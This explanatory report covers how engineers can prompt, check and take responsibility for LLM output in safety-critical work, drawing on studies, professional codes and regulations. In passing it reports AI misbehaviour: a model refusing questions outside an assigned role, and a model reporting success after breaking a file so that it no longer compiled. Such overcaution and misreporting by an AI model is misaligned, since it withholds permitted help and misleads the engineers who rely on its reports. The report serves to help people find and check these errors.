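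An engineer should therefore treat "not found" as the result of one search, not as proof that the record doesn't exist. Asking the AI to list the documents it searched and the terms it used makes it easier to continue the search by hand.

### Why a list of assumptions may mislead

Asking a model to list its assumptions is useful because a reviewer can then challenge the ones it states. But the list is also generated text, so it may omit the assumption that matters most, such as the weld efficiency of 1.0 in the pressure-vessel example, or include assumptions that played no part in the answer.

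A prompt's wording can make a model more likely to invent content. One form in Usman's experiment required a minimum number of themes, and GPT-5.5 supplied three themes from replies it had never seen. A request for "at least ten assumptions" could similarly produce three important ones buried among seven that the model added to reach the total. It is better to ask for assumptions that would change the result, and to accept "none identified" as an answer.

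The engineer should still check the list against the code formula or the procedure, as with the vessel.

### Is stated confidence worth asking for?

Many guides recommend asking a model to rate its confidence in its answers. These ratings are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers rated at 90% confidence are correct.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that the models could not have known. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was right. The researchers scored them with the Brier score:

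Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says "25%" every time scores 0.1875 on average. A model that is right 75% of the time but always claims 95% scores:

0.75 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.25 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.2275

This model is far more accurate than the guesser but scores worse, because its confidence is just as high when it is wrong as when it is right. An engineer could not use its confidence to decide what to check.

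Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. It was badly overconfident about exact words from books, which is perhaps the task most like quoting a clause from a standard.

On harder questions, a model's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered only 16% to 29% of a difficult test correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

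Confident wording is no more reliable than a stated percentage as a sign that an answer is right. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The models' internal numbers contained a fairly good signal of whether an answer was right, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to that signal.

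Stated confidence may still help an engineer decide what to check first, if the organisation has tested that model on similar questions. Low confidence is a good reason to look harder at an answer, but skipping a check because confidence is high is hard to justify.

### Which older techniques have newer models made useless?

Early prompt guides recommended many special phrases, and some of them worked. For Llama 2, a 2023 model, accuracy could differ by 45 percentage points between the best and worst wordings of a prompt, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

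Newer models seem less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the reported variation came from rigid scoring programs, which marked correct answers as wrong because the model had phrased them differently. When another model judged the answers by meaning, the differences shrank considerably. This doesn't rule out a large effect on an individual question, and Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, still found dramatic differences from small changes in wording.

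"Think step by step" is the clearest case of a phrase that has lost much of its value. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested it on 198 very hard science questions, asking each one 25 times. It raised the average accuracy of several older models by up to 13.5%. Models that already reason before they answer hardly benefited. Their accuracy rose about 3% on o3-mini and o4-mini and fell about 3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and answers took 20% to 80% longer.

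Engineers should still ask for the formula, inputs and intermediate results of a calculation. This may not make a modern model more accurate, but it gives the reviewer something to check.

Telling a model that it is an expert does little to improve its answers. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested expert roles on six models in *Playing Pretend*. On the question set that included engineering, no expert role significantly improved the scores of five models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained 8.9 points from the role of engineering expert, but its successor showed no significant gain. The successor also often refused to answer questions outside its assigned role, on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. It is therefore better to specify the material, the code edition and the units than to write "You are a world-class engineer."

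### One large prompt or several small steps?

The changes described so far affect a single request. With long documents, how an engineer divides the work also matters, as Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*. The researchers, from the University of Oldenburg and the car-parts supplier DENSO, wanted to find the changes between two versions of a customer's requirements. The real documents are confidential, so they demonstrated their method on versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a public standard for assessing development processes. Each version has about 150 pages.

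The first attempt used one large prompt that told the model to summarise a new section, find the matching old sections and list every change. The model skipped instructions and hallucinated, and fixing one part of the prompt tended to make another part work worse. Larger models reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

The team then divided the work according to four principles:

1. Define small tasks, each with a stated input and output.
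2. Use ordinary software wherever it can do the job.
3. Make the model's steps more robust, for example by combining the results of several models.
4. Check each output against conditions that any correct answer must meet.

In the new workflow, one model call summarises a section, another returns only the numbers of the matching old sections, and a third compares the texts. Ordinary software fetches the sections and passes them on. For every change, the model must quote the old and new wording, or indicate that one version has none. A program then checks for contradictions. If the model labels a requirement as new but the old text contains something very similar, the program warns the engineer.

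Cheng and colleagues report that working section by section was clearly better than the single prompt at finding matching sections. Combining the results of three models raised recall, the share of truly matching sections that the workflow found, to 0.79. A simple text-similarity filter then raised precision, the share of proposed matches that were correct, to 0.87, but slightly lowered recall.

The improved workflow still missed more than one in five matching sections. If it misses the old version of a requirement, the next step may report that requirement as new. The two figures cover only the matching step, not the final list of changes. Parts of the toolchain are already in industrial use. Cheng and colleagues mention substantial time savings but give no figures.

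They used the same approach to update a simplified design for automatic emergency braking, making one small change at a time and compiling the design after each. In one case the model reported success but had replaced a double colon with a full stop, so the file no longer compiled. The software keeps the last version that passed its checks, so engineers can return to it while they investigate.

### Treating a reused prompt as an engineering document

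A prompt that an engineer uses once needs no paperwork, but when forty engineers use the same prompt to extract flange limits, a mistake in it can affect all their calculations. An organisation can control a shared prompt much as it controls a calculation template. This idea comes from ordinary document control, not from an experiment.

| Item on record | Example for the flange prompt |
|---|---|
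| Owner | A named piping engineer, who approves every change |
| Purpose and limits | Finds pressure limits for carbon-steel flanges, but not for gaskets or valves |
| Version | 1.3, with the exact text and the reason for the last change |
| Model and settings | The model version, standing instructions, search settings and document collection |
| Test cases | 30 questions with answers that an engineer has taken from the standard |
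| Retest | After any change to the prompt, model, settings or documents |

The test cases should include situations where the tool is most likely to fail. Some should have no answer in the documents, so that "not found" is correct. Others could include a superseded edition beside the current one, or a wrong figure that a colleague supposedly prefers. The owner should set a few cases aside while improving the prompt, because it is easy to adjust the wording until it works only for the known questions.

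One run of each case is not enough. If the tool answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a single run has a 10% chance of exposing the fault, while ten runs have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An average can also hide inconsistent answers. In the step-by-step experiment by Meincke and colleagues, the phrase generally raised the average accuracy of older models, but several of them answered fewer questions correctly on all 25 attempts.

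Changing the model calls for a full retest, even if the new model is better overall. Parikh's results show that the word "right?" can push an old model towards agreement and a new one away from it. A prompt carefully adjusted to one model may therefore contain corrections that the next one doesn't need. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the owner should keep the version fixed where possible, or rerun the test cases on a schedule.

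Passing the retest shows that the prompt still works on those 30 questions. They will probably not cover the next flange an engineer asks about, so the engineer still needs to check the table in the standard.

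## Who is responsible for a decision that AI helped to make?

Suppose the tool in the flange example reads the 150 °C row of the table and returns a limit of 15.8 bar instead of 14.6. A junior engineer copies the figure into a calculation, a senior engineer approves it, and the plant runs the line at 15 bar. Four parties could have prevented this, and each had a different duty.

| Party | Duty | In the flange example |
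|---|---|---|
| User | Check the output, and tell the approver where AI helped | Opens the standard before copying the figure |
| Responsible engineer, the named person who approves the work and answers for it | Understand the work well enough to defend it, or reject it | Asks where 15.8 came from |
| Employer or licence holder | Provide suitable tools, competent people, time and a checking procedure | Tests the shared prompt and limits how many calculations one person has to approve |
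| Supplier | Describe the tool's limits honestly and give notice of changes | Tells the plant that the tool sometimes misreads tables |

One party's failure rarely excuses another's. The parties may also answer to different authorities. A professional body can discipline an engineer, a safety regulator can act against a plant's licence holder, and a court can award damages. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the engineering regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, leaves legal liability to the courts, but an engineer who ignores it could face discipline.

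### A careful report and a careless design

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) describes an environmental engineer whose mentor has just retired and who uses unfamiliar AI tools for two jobs in its ethics case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case names nobody and reads as an exercise rather than a real incident.

For the first job, the tool drafts a report on a groundwater contaminant. The engineer checks the key facts against journal articles and applies their seal, the stamp with which a licensed engineer takes professional responsibility for a document. For the second, the tool produces plans and specifications for groundwater infrastructure, and the engineer only skims them. The client then finds misaligned dimensions and discovers that safety features required by local regulations are missing.

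NSPE's Board of Ethical Review accepted the use of AI to write the report because the engineer knew the subject and had checked the text thoroughly. It faulted the engineer for entering the client's information into an open tool without permission, which the Board considered equivalent to making it public, and for leaving out technical citations. The Board found that using an AI tool for the plans was acceptable, but that sealing its output after a cursory review was unethical.

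The Board based this on "responsible charge", a term in American licensing law for an engineer's control over the work. NSPE defines it as active engagement from conception to completion, and excludes reviewing documents afterwards without having been involved in the design. Even an engineer who checks the finished draft excellently may therefore not meet this definition if all they did before that was type a request.

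The Board advises directing the tool as one would an intern, by setting constraints first and then challenging its output. The comparison is useful but limited, because a supervisor can learn something by asking an intern why they chose a dimension, whereas an LLM's explanation may have little to do with how it produced the number.

The Board has applied similar reasoning to older technology. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal documents they had prepared with computer-aided design. In 1998 it found that an engineer acted unethically by offering design services in a field where they had no experience, after buying a CD-ROM marketed as making highway design as easy as clicking a mouse.

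### Where professional bodies agree and differ

Professional bodies agree that using AI does not reduce an engineer's responsibility. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026), written for the federation Engineers Europe, describes sign-off as a personal responsibility that an engineer cannot delegate to a tool. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors reached the same conclusion in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). It needed no new rule, because existing rules already make engineers responsible for whatever they seal.

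The details vary more. The table compares NSPE and PEGNL with Engineers and Geoscientists BC, British Columbia's regulator, and the Institution of Structural Engineers, a British chartered body. Ontario has also adopted the BC regulator's advisory, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), as a guideline. The Institution of Structural Engineers covers LLMs in *Calculation models* and company policy in *Implementing AI in structural engineering*.

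| Body | Supervision and approval | Telling the client | Confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | The engineer directs the work from the start | No duty unless the contract requires it, but engineers should consider it | Get the client's consent before using an open tool |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | A supervisor takes the same care as if they had used the tool. A separate engineer reviews high-risk work | No explicit duty, but consider sharing the risks | Suppliers may gain access to data or train on it |
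| PEGNL | A professional reviews, challenges and approves critical decisions | Required where AI "materially influences" a deliverable | Identify and manage privacy and security risks |
| Institution of Structural Engineers | A competent chartered or licensed engineer checks issued work and accepts responsibility | Always be open about what the AI does and what data it collects | Keep project data out of public tools, and check the supplier's terms for built-in ones |

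The bodies also set different tests of competence. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advises that engineers should not use AI on a project unless they are already competent in the subject. *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, APEGA, adds that anyone who cannot judge an AI tool's risks and the validity of its results should not use it. The flange calculation needs competence in both the subject and the tool, because an expert in piping may not know that the tool can retrieve a superseded standard.

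Engineers and Geoscientists BC has a much stricter rule for projects with safety or environmental risks, where engineers should not rely on an AI output unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind it. Taken literally, this would rule out LLMs, since nobody can fully trace why a model produced a particular figure. PEGNL accepts that most LLM tools cannot be inspected in this way and expects more independent review to compensate. This approach is easier to follow, because an engineer can trace a pressure limit to the standard without knowing how the model arrived at it. But it makes the safety of the work depend heavily on the reviewer.

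A supervisor can take proper care over AI-assisted work only if they know which parts AI produced. Engineers therefore need to tell the colleague who approves the work, even where they have no duty to tell the client.

NSPE's case is inconsistent about disclosure to clients. Its discussion concludes that AI shaped the report and design enough to warrant disclosure, but its final ruling finds no obligation to disclose. PEGNL's rule is firmer, though it gives no threshold for "materially". A reasonable test might be whether a wrong output could have changed a figure, a requirement or a conclusion. Under that test, an engineer would disclose the flange search but not a grammar check. Engineers and Geoscientists BC makes a similar distinction for project records. Help with grammar may need no record, but engineers must document AI-generated results and design decisions as fully as their own calculations,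 and keep the records for at least ten years.

To keep checkers independent, the Institution of Structural Engineers also says that, for the more demanding checks in the UK's standard for roads and bridges, the design team must record which LLM it used and the checkers should not use a tool based on the same model. Two company tools with different names may run on the same commercial model, so finding out takes some investigation. Different models may also make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, so using a different model is only a minimum precaution.

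Data rules may also prevent an engineer from uploading the standard that a good prompt relies on. Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* warns that even storing a PDF of a New Zealand standard on an AI supplier's secure server breaches copyright without a specific licence. The engineer can summarise the requirements instead, but the summary may leave out an important exception.

Other bodies have so far given more general advice. In its *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026), the Engineering Council expects UK engineers to manage technology safely and responsibly throughout its life. In Australia, Australian Manufacturing's *Engineers cite productivity as AI’s biggest impact on profession, survey finds* quotes a speaker named Goerke as saying that AI does not replace engineering "expertise, judgement or accountability". Neither statement covers whether an engineer should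 disclose a draft or how to supervise it.

### What does the supplier answer for?

Engineers Australia, the country's main professional body for engineers, argues in *Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) that AI developers cannot escape responsibility with disclaimers such as "use with caution". NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774—Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that people who design or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the standards of licensed engineers.

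In *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the engineering firm SGH and the law firm Donovan Hatem expect suppliers' contracts to disclaim liability for AI outputs and leave the engineer's firm responsible. A professional who passes on a wrong AI output may then face a negligence claim from the client, according to HCR Law's *AI and professional negligence*.

An employer should therefore settle the supplier's duties before buying the tool. PEGNL expects engineers to choose reputable suppliers that publish their tools' limitations and known biases. For a tool that searches documents, engineers must also record the sources it draws on and assess their quality. The contract could also require the supplier to give notice of model updates and report known faults promptly. These terms would give the people responsible for the flange calculation a better chance of finding the error,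 but they would not shift that responsibility to the supplier.

### Which rules bind, and do they cover a drafting tool?

In September 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sorts AI uses by how independently the system acts and how serious its failure would be. A tool that helps to design or maintain a safety system falls into a group where people can check the output before acting on it, but an undetected error could seriously affect safety. The regulators want robust verification for that group.

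They also show how a seemingly minor use can affect safety. An AI tool might analyse maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommend dropping some tasks. If the turbine then trips more often, so will the reactor, which puts extra demand on the safety systems. A manager who classed the tool as low risk because it only dealt with the turbine would miss this.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC are less certain about responsibility than the professional bodies. They write that when a machine makes decisions, a human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour. This may be because their paper also covers AI that acts with little or no human involvement, while the professional codes deal with work that an engineer chooses to approve.

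The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, gives expert opinion on subjects including human factors and risk. Its editorial note excludes questions of responsibility, "legal or otherwise", so it cannot establish who is responsible for a wrong calculation.

The NRC now writes "super intelligence", or SI, on its web page where it used to write AI. The page applies the term to fairly ordinary tools, such as language processing that classifies event reports, so the new name does not mean a new class of technology or new duties. In October 2024, the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clarification.

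Existing American rules therefore matter more than any AI paper. The regulation 10 CFR 50.9 requires information that a licensee gives the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 requires someone other than the original designer to verify safety-related designs. It also lets a licensee delegate quality-assurance work but not responsibility for the programme. These rules apply to a document whether a person or an LLM drafted it, although they don't mention AI.

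Three articles of the European Union's AI Act concern the people who use AI. Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", whatever the tool's risk level. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage such training. Older summaries may describe a different duty from the one lawmakers adopted in 2026, so employers should check the adopted wording.

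Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover only "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas or water. An assistant that drafts a calculation for an engineer to check would not normally qualify. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

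| Text | Does it bind? | Does it cover an engineer's drafting tool? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.9 and Appendix B | Yes, already, for US nuclear licensees | Yes, through the documents and designs it helps to produce |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors rules | Yes, already, for licensed engineers | Yes, through sealed work |
| PEGNL guideline | Breaches can lead to discipline. Approved in May 2026 | Yes, directly |
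| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper | No. The regulators call it neither a requirement nor guidance | Yes, as something to consider |
| IAEA report | No. It does not represent a consensus of member states | As background |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | In force since February 2025, amended in July 2026 | Yes, because it does not depend on risk level |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Usually not |

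The rules that most clearly cover a drafting tool are thus mostly the ordinary ones about accurate documents and competent approval.

### Errors that reached a government

The best-known case of AI errors in delivered professional work is a 2025 report by the consulting firm Deloitte to the Australian government, about a system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

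Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o tool, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

A few weeks later, The Independent, a local news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the province for almost C$1.6 million. Deloitte stood by the recommendations and said it had used AI selectively, to support a small number of research citations.

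In both cases, the recommendations remained after some of their references were removed. That may be reasonable if other evidence supported them, but a safety case would need a closer look. An engineer who removes a false reference from a safety argument has to show what now supports the claim or withdraw it.

Engineering cases with this much public detail are hard to find, but that is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. Rudge could spot the false references from outside because he knew the field and anyone can look up a book. An outsider would have had no such way to notice a false containment leak rate like the one in the Idaho National Laboratory draft. Many engineering documents are also confidential, and a wrong figure may do no visible harm for years.

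### Does being responsible make people check?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students again flew a simple computer simulation with an aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers told some of them they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part of it they had to justify.

Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other things, such as responding quickly, did not have the same effect. If an employer praises a reviewer for speed and asks about accuracy only after an accident, requiring the reviewer's signature may therefore do little to improve checking.

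The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Most pilots already have a strong sense of responsibility, so telling them they are accountable may add little. The same could be true of engineers who already sign for their work.

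Neither experiment involved engineers or long documents, and the participants could check the aid in seconds by looking at other instruments. A strong sense of responsibility will not help an engineer find a missing inspection report if they have one afternoon and no access to the archive.

### Can the signature put blame on the wrong person?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, gives a reason to distrust the rule that the human is always responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest person, even if they had little control over what happened. She compares that person to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside, because the blame they take protects the reputations of the system and the organisation behind it.

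One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room led operators to believe the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Blaming the operators for misreading the plant was easier than seeing how its design had misled them.

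Unlike those operators, an engineer approving a document usually has more time, can go back to the records, and can decline to sign. Elish's objection is therefore weaker for a calculation with one traceable figure, but much stronger when an engineer receives a 208-page draft on Friday with a Monday deadline.

The professional codes could make this problem better or worse. PEGNL does not allow engineers to blame software in disciplinary proceedings. That rule alone could let an employer buy the tool, double the workload and leave the engineer to take the consequences. But PEGNL also requires firms to set policies, audit their AI systems and provide resources and training. A complaints committee that considers both sets of requirements can ask whether the engineer had a fair chance of finding the error.

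Removing the named engineer would not solve the problem either, because a check that several people share can easily be missed. One person should still be responsible for the approval, and a named manager should be separately responsible for the conditions in which that person works.

### What an employer owes the person who signs

To stop an error, the responsible engineer needs time to look for it, sources to check the draft against, the competence to recognise a discrepancy, and the right to reject the work. An employer who relies on the engineer's signature as a safeguard must ensure the engineer has all four, because if one is missing, the other three may not help.

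Review time is the easiest resource to calculate. Suppose an engineer has 20 hours a week for reviews and each draft needs two hours, so they can review ten. If AI lets the team produce 20 drafts a week and nothing else changes, the employer will have halved the time for each review to one hour, probably without anyone having decided to. The employer can add reviewers, accept fewer drafts, or decide openly which ones need less scrutiny.

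The engineer needs access to the original records as well as the tool's citations. They also need to know which parts AI drafted, which version of the tool the team used, and which documents the tool could search. If the supplier or the IT department cannot provide this, the engineer may still verify a quoted figure, but will struggle to judge whether the draft leaves something out.

Engineers who use AI have to be competent in the engineering itself. Engineers and Geoscientists BC suggests asking whether the engineer could have produced the same result by conventional methods. The Institution of Structural Engineers points out that many countries require "competent persons" to carry out design, and asks employers whether AI-assisted design still meets that requirement. The Institution also suggests withholding these tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand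 the process themselves. This would slow some work now, but those engineers will eventually be responsible for signing off designs.

The right to refuse is the hardest to guarantee, because rejecting a draft delays the project and annoys people the engineer works with every day. The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends a process for reporting concerns, possibly anonymously, that includes the power to shut down an unsafe tool and trace other projects it may have affected. BINDT's *Engineering Council updates whistleblowing guidance* (2025) adds that engineers should be able to raise concerns while "feeling protected".

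Whistleblowing is a last resort, and an engineer should not need it to reject a calculation. If they write "not approved, source of pressure limit not found", the work should stop until someone finds the source. If a manager can take the same draft to a more agreeable colleague for approval, the refusal may protect the first engineer but nobody else.

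## How can an organisation build checks into its workflow?

An engineer can refuse a flawed draft more easily if work cannot continue without their approval. Safety-critical industries call such a step a hold point, and a named person must approve the work before it proceeds. Each hold point adds time, so an organisation has to decide which AI-assisted tasks need one.

### Which tasks need the strongest checks?

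Many safety-critical organisations follow a graded approach, matching the strength of a check to the consequence of an error. For AI-assisted work, they should also ask how likely the existing process is to find the error before anyone acts on it. The tasks in this table are illustrative.

| | The existing process would probably find the error | The existing process could easily miss it |
|---|---|---|
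| Minor consequence | Layout of a training slide. The author looks it over | Notes of a meeting about office space. Someone who attended reads them |
| Serious consequence | A script that must pass tests written from the requirement. An engineer reviews the tests | A summary of inspection reports that decides how long a pipe stays in service. A second engineer searches the records, and a hold point follows |

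Priorities for checking depend on both how often a tool makes errors and how often those errors are caught. Suppose an LLM makes an error in 5% of its scripts and tests catch 99% of those errors, while another tool makes an error in 1% of its summaries and reviewers catch half. Undetected errors would then be ten times as common in the summaries (0.5%) as in the scripts (0.05%), even though the tool that wrote the summaries is more accurate.

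The past performance of an organisation's checks may be a poor guide to how well they will catch AI errors, because the organisation designed them around human mistakes. A checker may examine the arithmetic closely, because people often get it wrong, but not ask whether this kind of reactor has the cooling system the draft describes. The Idaho National Laboratory draft, for example, described systems from other kinds of reactor.

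Alexander also recommends matching effort to risk. He thinks people can generate pictures for a presentation without any formal process, but for something like summarising medical investigations, he wants them to foresee likely failures, take steps to prevent or detect them, and monitor whether those steps work. He warns that this can be more like building custom software than using a vendor's program, and that a use that worked well as a prototype may prove unviable. A budget that covers only the software licence will therefore be too small for high-risk work.

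### Three schemes for grading AI use

Several recent schemes sort AI uses in more detail. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, classifies uses of LLMs in safety-critical engineering by autonomy, impact and how observable the output is. An extended version of the paper names this the IAO taxonomy. Observability should be a separate criterion because an engineer can measure a generated bracket but cannot see which reports a search missed.

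Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a research report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has one scale for autonomy and a separate grid for the consequences of failure. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) combines four levels of autonomy with three levels of impact.

| Scheme | Intended for | How it accounts for whether people can catch an error |
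|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Wagner | Engineering of safety-critical systems | Observability is a separate dimension |
| Adelard | Control and instrumentation in nuclear plants | Failures are either detectable or undetectable |
| Otten and colleagues | Systems engineering in general | Mainly through autonomy, as the extent to which a person can intervene or correct the model |

Adelard's grid is the easiest to apply to a drafting tool:

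| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

"Undetectable" here includes failures that only an in-depth human analysis would reveal, and outputs that are "plausible but wrong". The false containment leak rate in the Idaho draft fits that description. A reviewer had full authority to correct it, but nothing in the text would have prompted them to. Autonomy is therefore a weak guide for the tools engineers use to write and calculate, because a person nearly always approves the result. It is more useful when an AI agent can change a database or issue a document itself.

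Each scheme can mislead someone who reads it quickly. Adelard rates information and advice as low-risk on its autonomy scale, but warns that either could be high-risk if it misled operators about critical work. It also lists LLM assistants that generate safety documents among the uses with minimal direct safety risk, but adds that design errors could have a significant impact if nobody checks the output. Otten and colleagues give summarisation tools as an example of low risk, but that rating suits summaries of meeting notes better than summaries of inspection histories. An organisation should rate each use of a tool instead of the tool itself, and go by the highest rating that applies.

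The organisation should also consider how often people use the tool. Because the frequency of failure is hard to estimate for AI, Adelard leaves it out of its grid. Otten and colleagues suggest counting the scale of use as a form of exposure. By that reasoning, a prompt that forty engineers share should get a higher grade than the same prompt used once.

Neither scheme is proven. Otten and colleagues call theirs a first step towards standard practice, and Adelard's report, which ONR commissioned but has not adopted as a rule, is a plan for further research.

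### Tan's framework, step by step

One engineering task can contain several kinds of work, so a single grade for the whole task may be too strict for some parts and too lax for others. Tan therefore assigns checks to each part separately. His framework, published as a preprint in October 2026, has five main steps.

1. Divide the work into units that are small enough for one method of acceptance. For each unit, write down what the output must satisfy and which inputs are valid.
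2. Decide whether AI takes part. If an established program already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, keep the program. If AI cannot help or the organisation does not permit it, people do the work. If AI may help but its output may not become the finished product, it only gives advice.
3. If AI may make the finished product, choose how to accept it. Use a deterministic check if a sound one exists, or a statistical test if engineers have calibrated one. Otherwise an authorised person decides.
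4. Name the fallback, such as another attempt or manual work, before starting.
5. Record the evidence that these arrangements are in place. Until that evidence is adequate, the existing process continues without AI.

These decisions lead to one of six arrangements.

| Tan's type | In plain words | What it ensures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI makes the product, and software admits it only if it passes every fixed check | Admitted products meet the written rules, if the checking software is sound | The rules leave out something the job requires |
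| B | AI makes many similar products, and a calibrated score decides which to admit | The error rate among admitted products stays below a stated limit, at a stated confidence | Any single product may be wrong |
| C, adjudicate | AI writes a draft, and an authorised person accepts, revises or rejects it | No draft goes out without that person's recorded acceptance | The person misses an error |
| C, assist | A person does the work, with AI only as a labelled adviser | A named person made the decision | The advice misleads them |
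| D | An established program does the work | The organisation keeps a method whose validation it knows | Someone sets up the problem badly |
| E | People do the work without AI | No AI output enters the product | Ordinary human error |

The checks Tan describes provide different kinds of assurance, so he does not rank them from weak to strong. A person's recorded acceptance shows who made the decision, but not that it was right. His framework also gives engineers alternatives to relying on human review everywhere.

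A check counts only once it exists and there is evidence that it works. If a team is still planning its checking software, an authorised person has to judge the AI's drafts in the meantime. This rule should prevent the common, overoptimistic practice of starting to use AI in reliance on a safeguard that doesn't exist yet.

Type B needs a lot of data. Under the sampling rule described earlier, engineers would have to check 299 admitted outputs and find no errors to support an error limit of 1%, or 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. If the score admits only 60% of outputs, they would have to generate about 500 to get 299. The result applies only to the kind of task and the version of the model they tested, so Type B does not suit a one-off design.

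Dividing the work can also leave gaps. Software might compare every number in a report with its source while an engineer reviews only the clarity of the text. Neither would then check whether the numbers describe the right operating condition. Tan requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, but acknowledges that this is generally a matter of judgement, not proof.

### When does a gated AI process beat the old one?

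Tan also derives a condition for comparing an AI-assisted process with the one it supplements. It applies to recurring work, where a gate admits some AI outputs and sends the rest to a fallback:

gain in correct results ≥ *a* × (*q* − *r* − *f*)

Here *a* is the share of outputs that the gate admits, and *q* is the old process's error rate on those jobs. Among admitted outputs, *r* is the share that break the written rules, and *f* is the share that satisfy the rules but not the real requirement. The formula assumes that the fallback does as well on rejected jobs as the old process would have.

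In an invented example, a deterministic gate admits 70% of drafts. The gate is sound, so *r* is zero, but 1% of the admitted drafts meet the rules and not the real need. If engineers working alone get 4% of these jobs wrong, the gain is 0.7 × (4 − 0 − 1), or 2.1 percentage points. But if the gate admits mostly easy jobs, on which engineers get only 0.5% wrong, the result is 0.7 × (0.5 − 0 − 1), a loss of 0.35 points.

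An organisation that compares the AI's error rate with its engineers' overall error rate could therefore adopt a process that makes its work worse. It needs to know its engineers' error rate on the jobs that the gate would admit, and few organisations are likely to have that figure.

### What happened in the wing-spar case?

Tan's wing-spar study covered an aluminium segment fixed at one end and loaded at the other. In one of its 17 units, AI could make the finished product, subject to deterministic checks. Six units kept established programs. In four, a person had to accept an AI draft, and in the other six, a person made the decision with AI advice.

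Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program in a fresh session, without access to the checking software or an existing reference program. Tan had already tested the checking software on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject. The model was allowed three attempts. If all three had failed, an engineer's program would have gone through the same checks, and work would have stopped if that program failed too.

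The first attempt passed all 23 checks, so the fallback was never needed. Tan points out that one success does not show how often the model would succeed.

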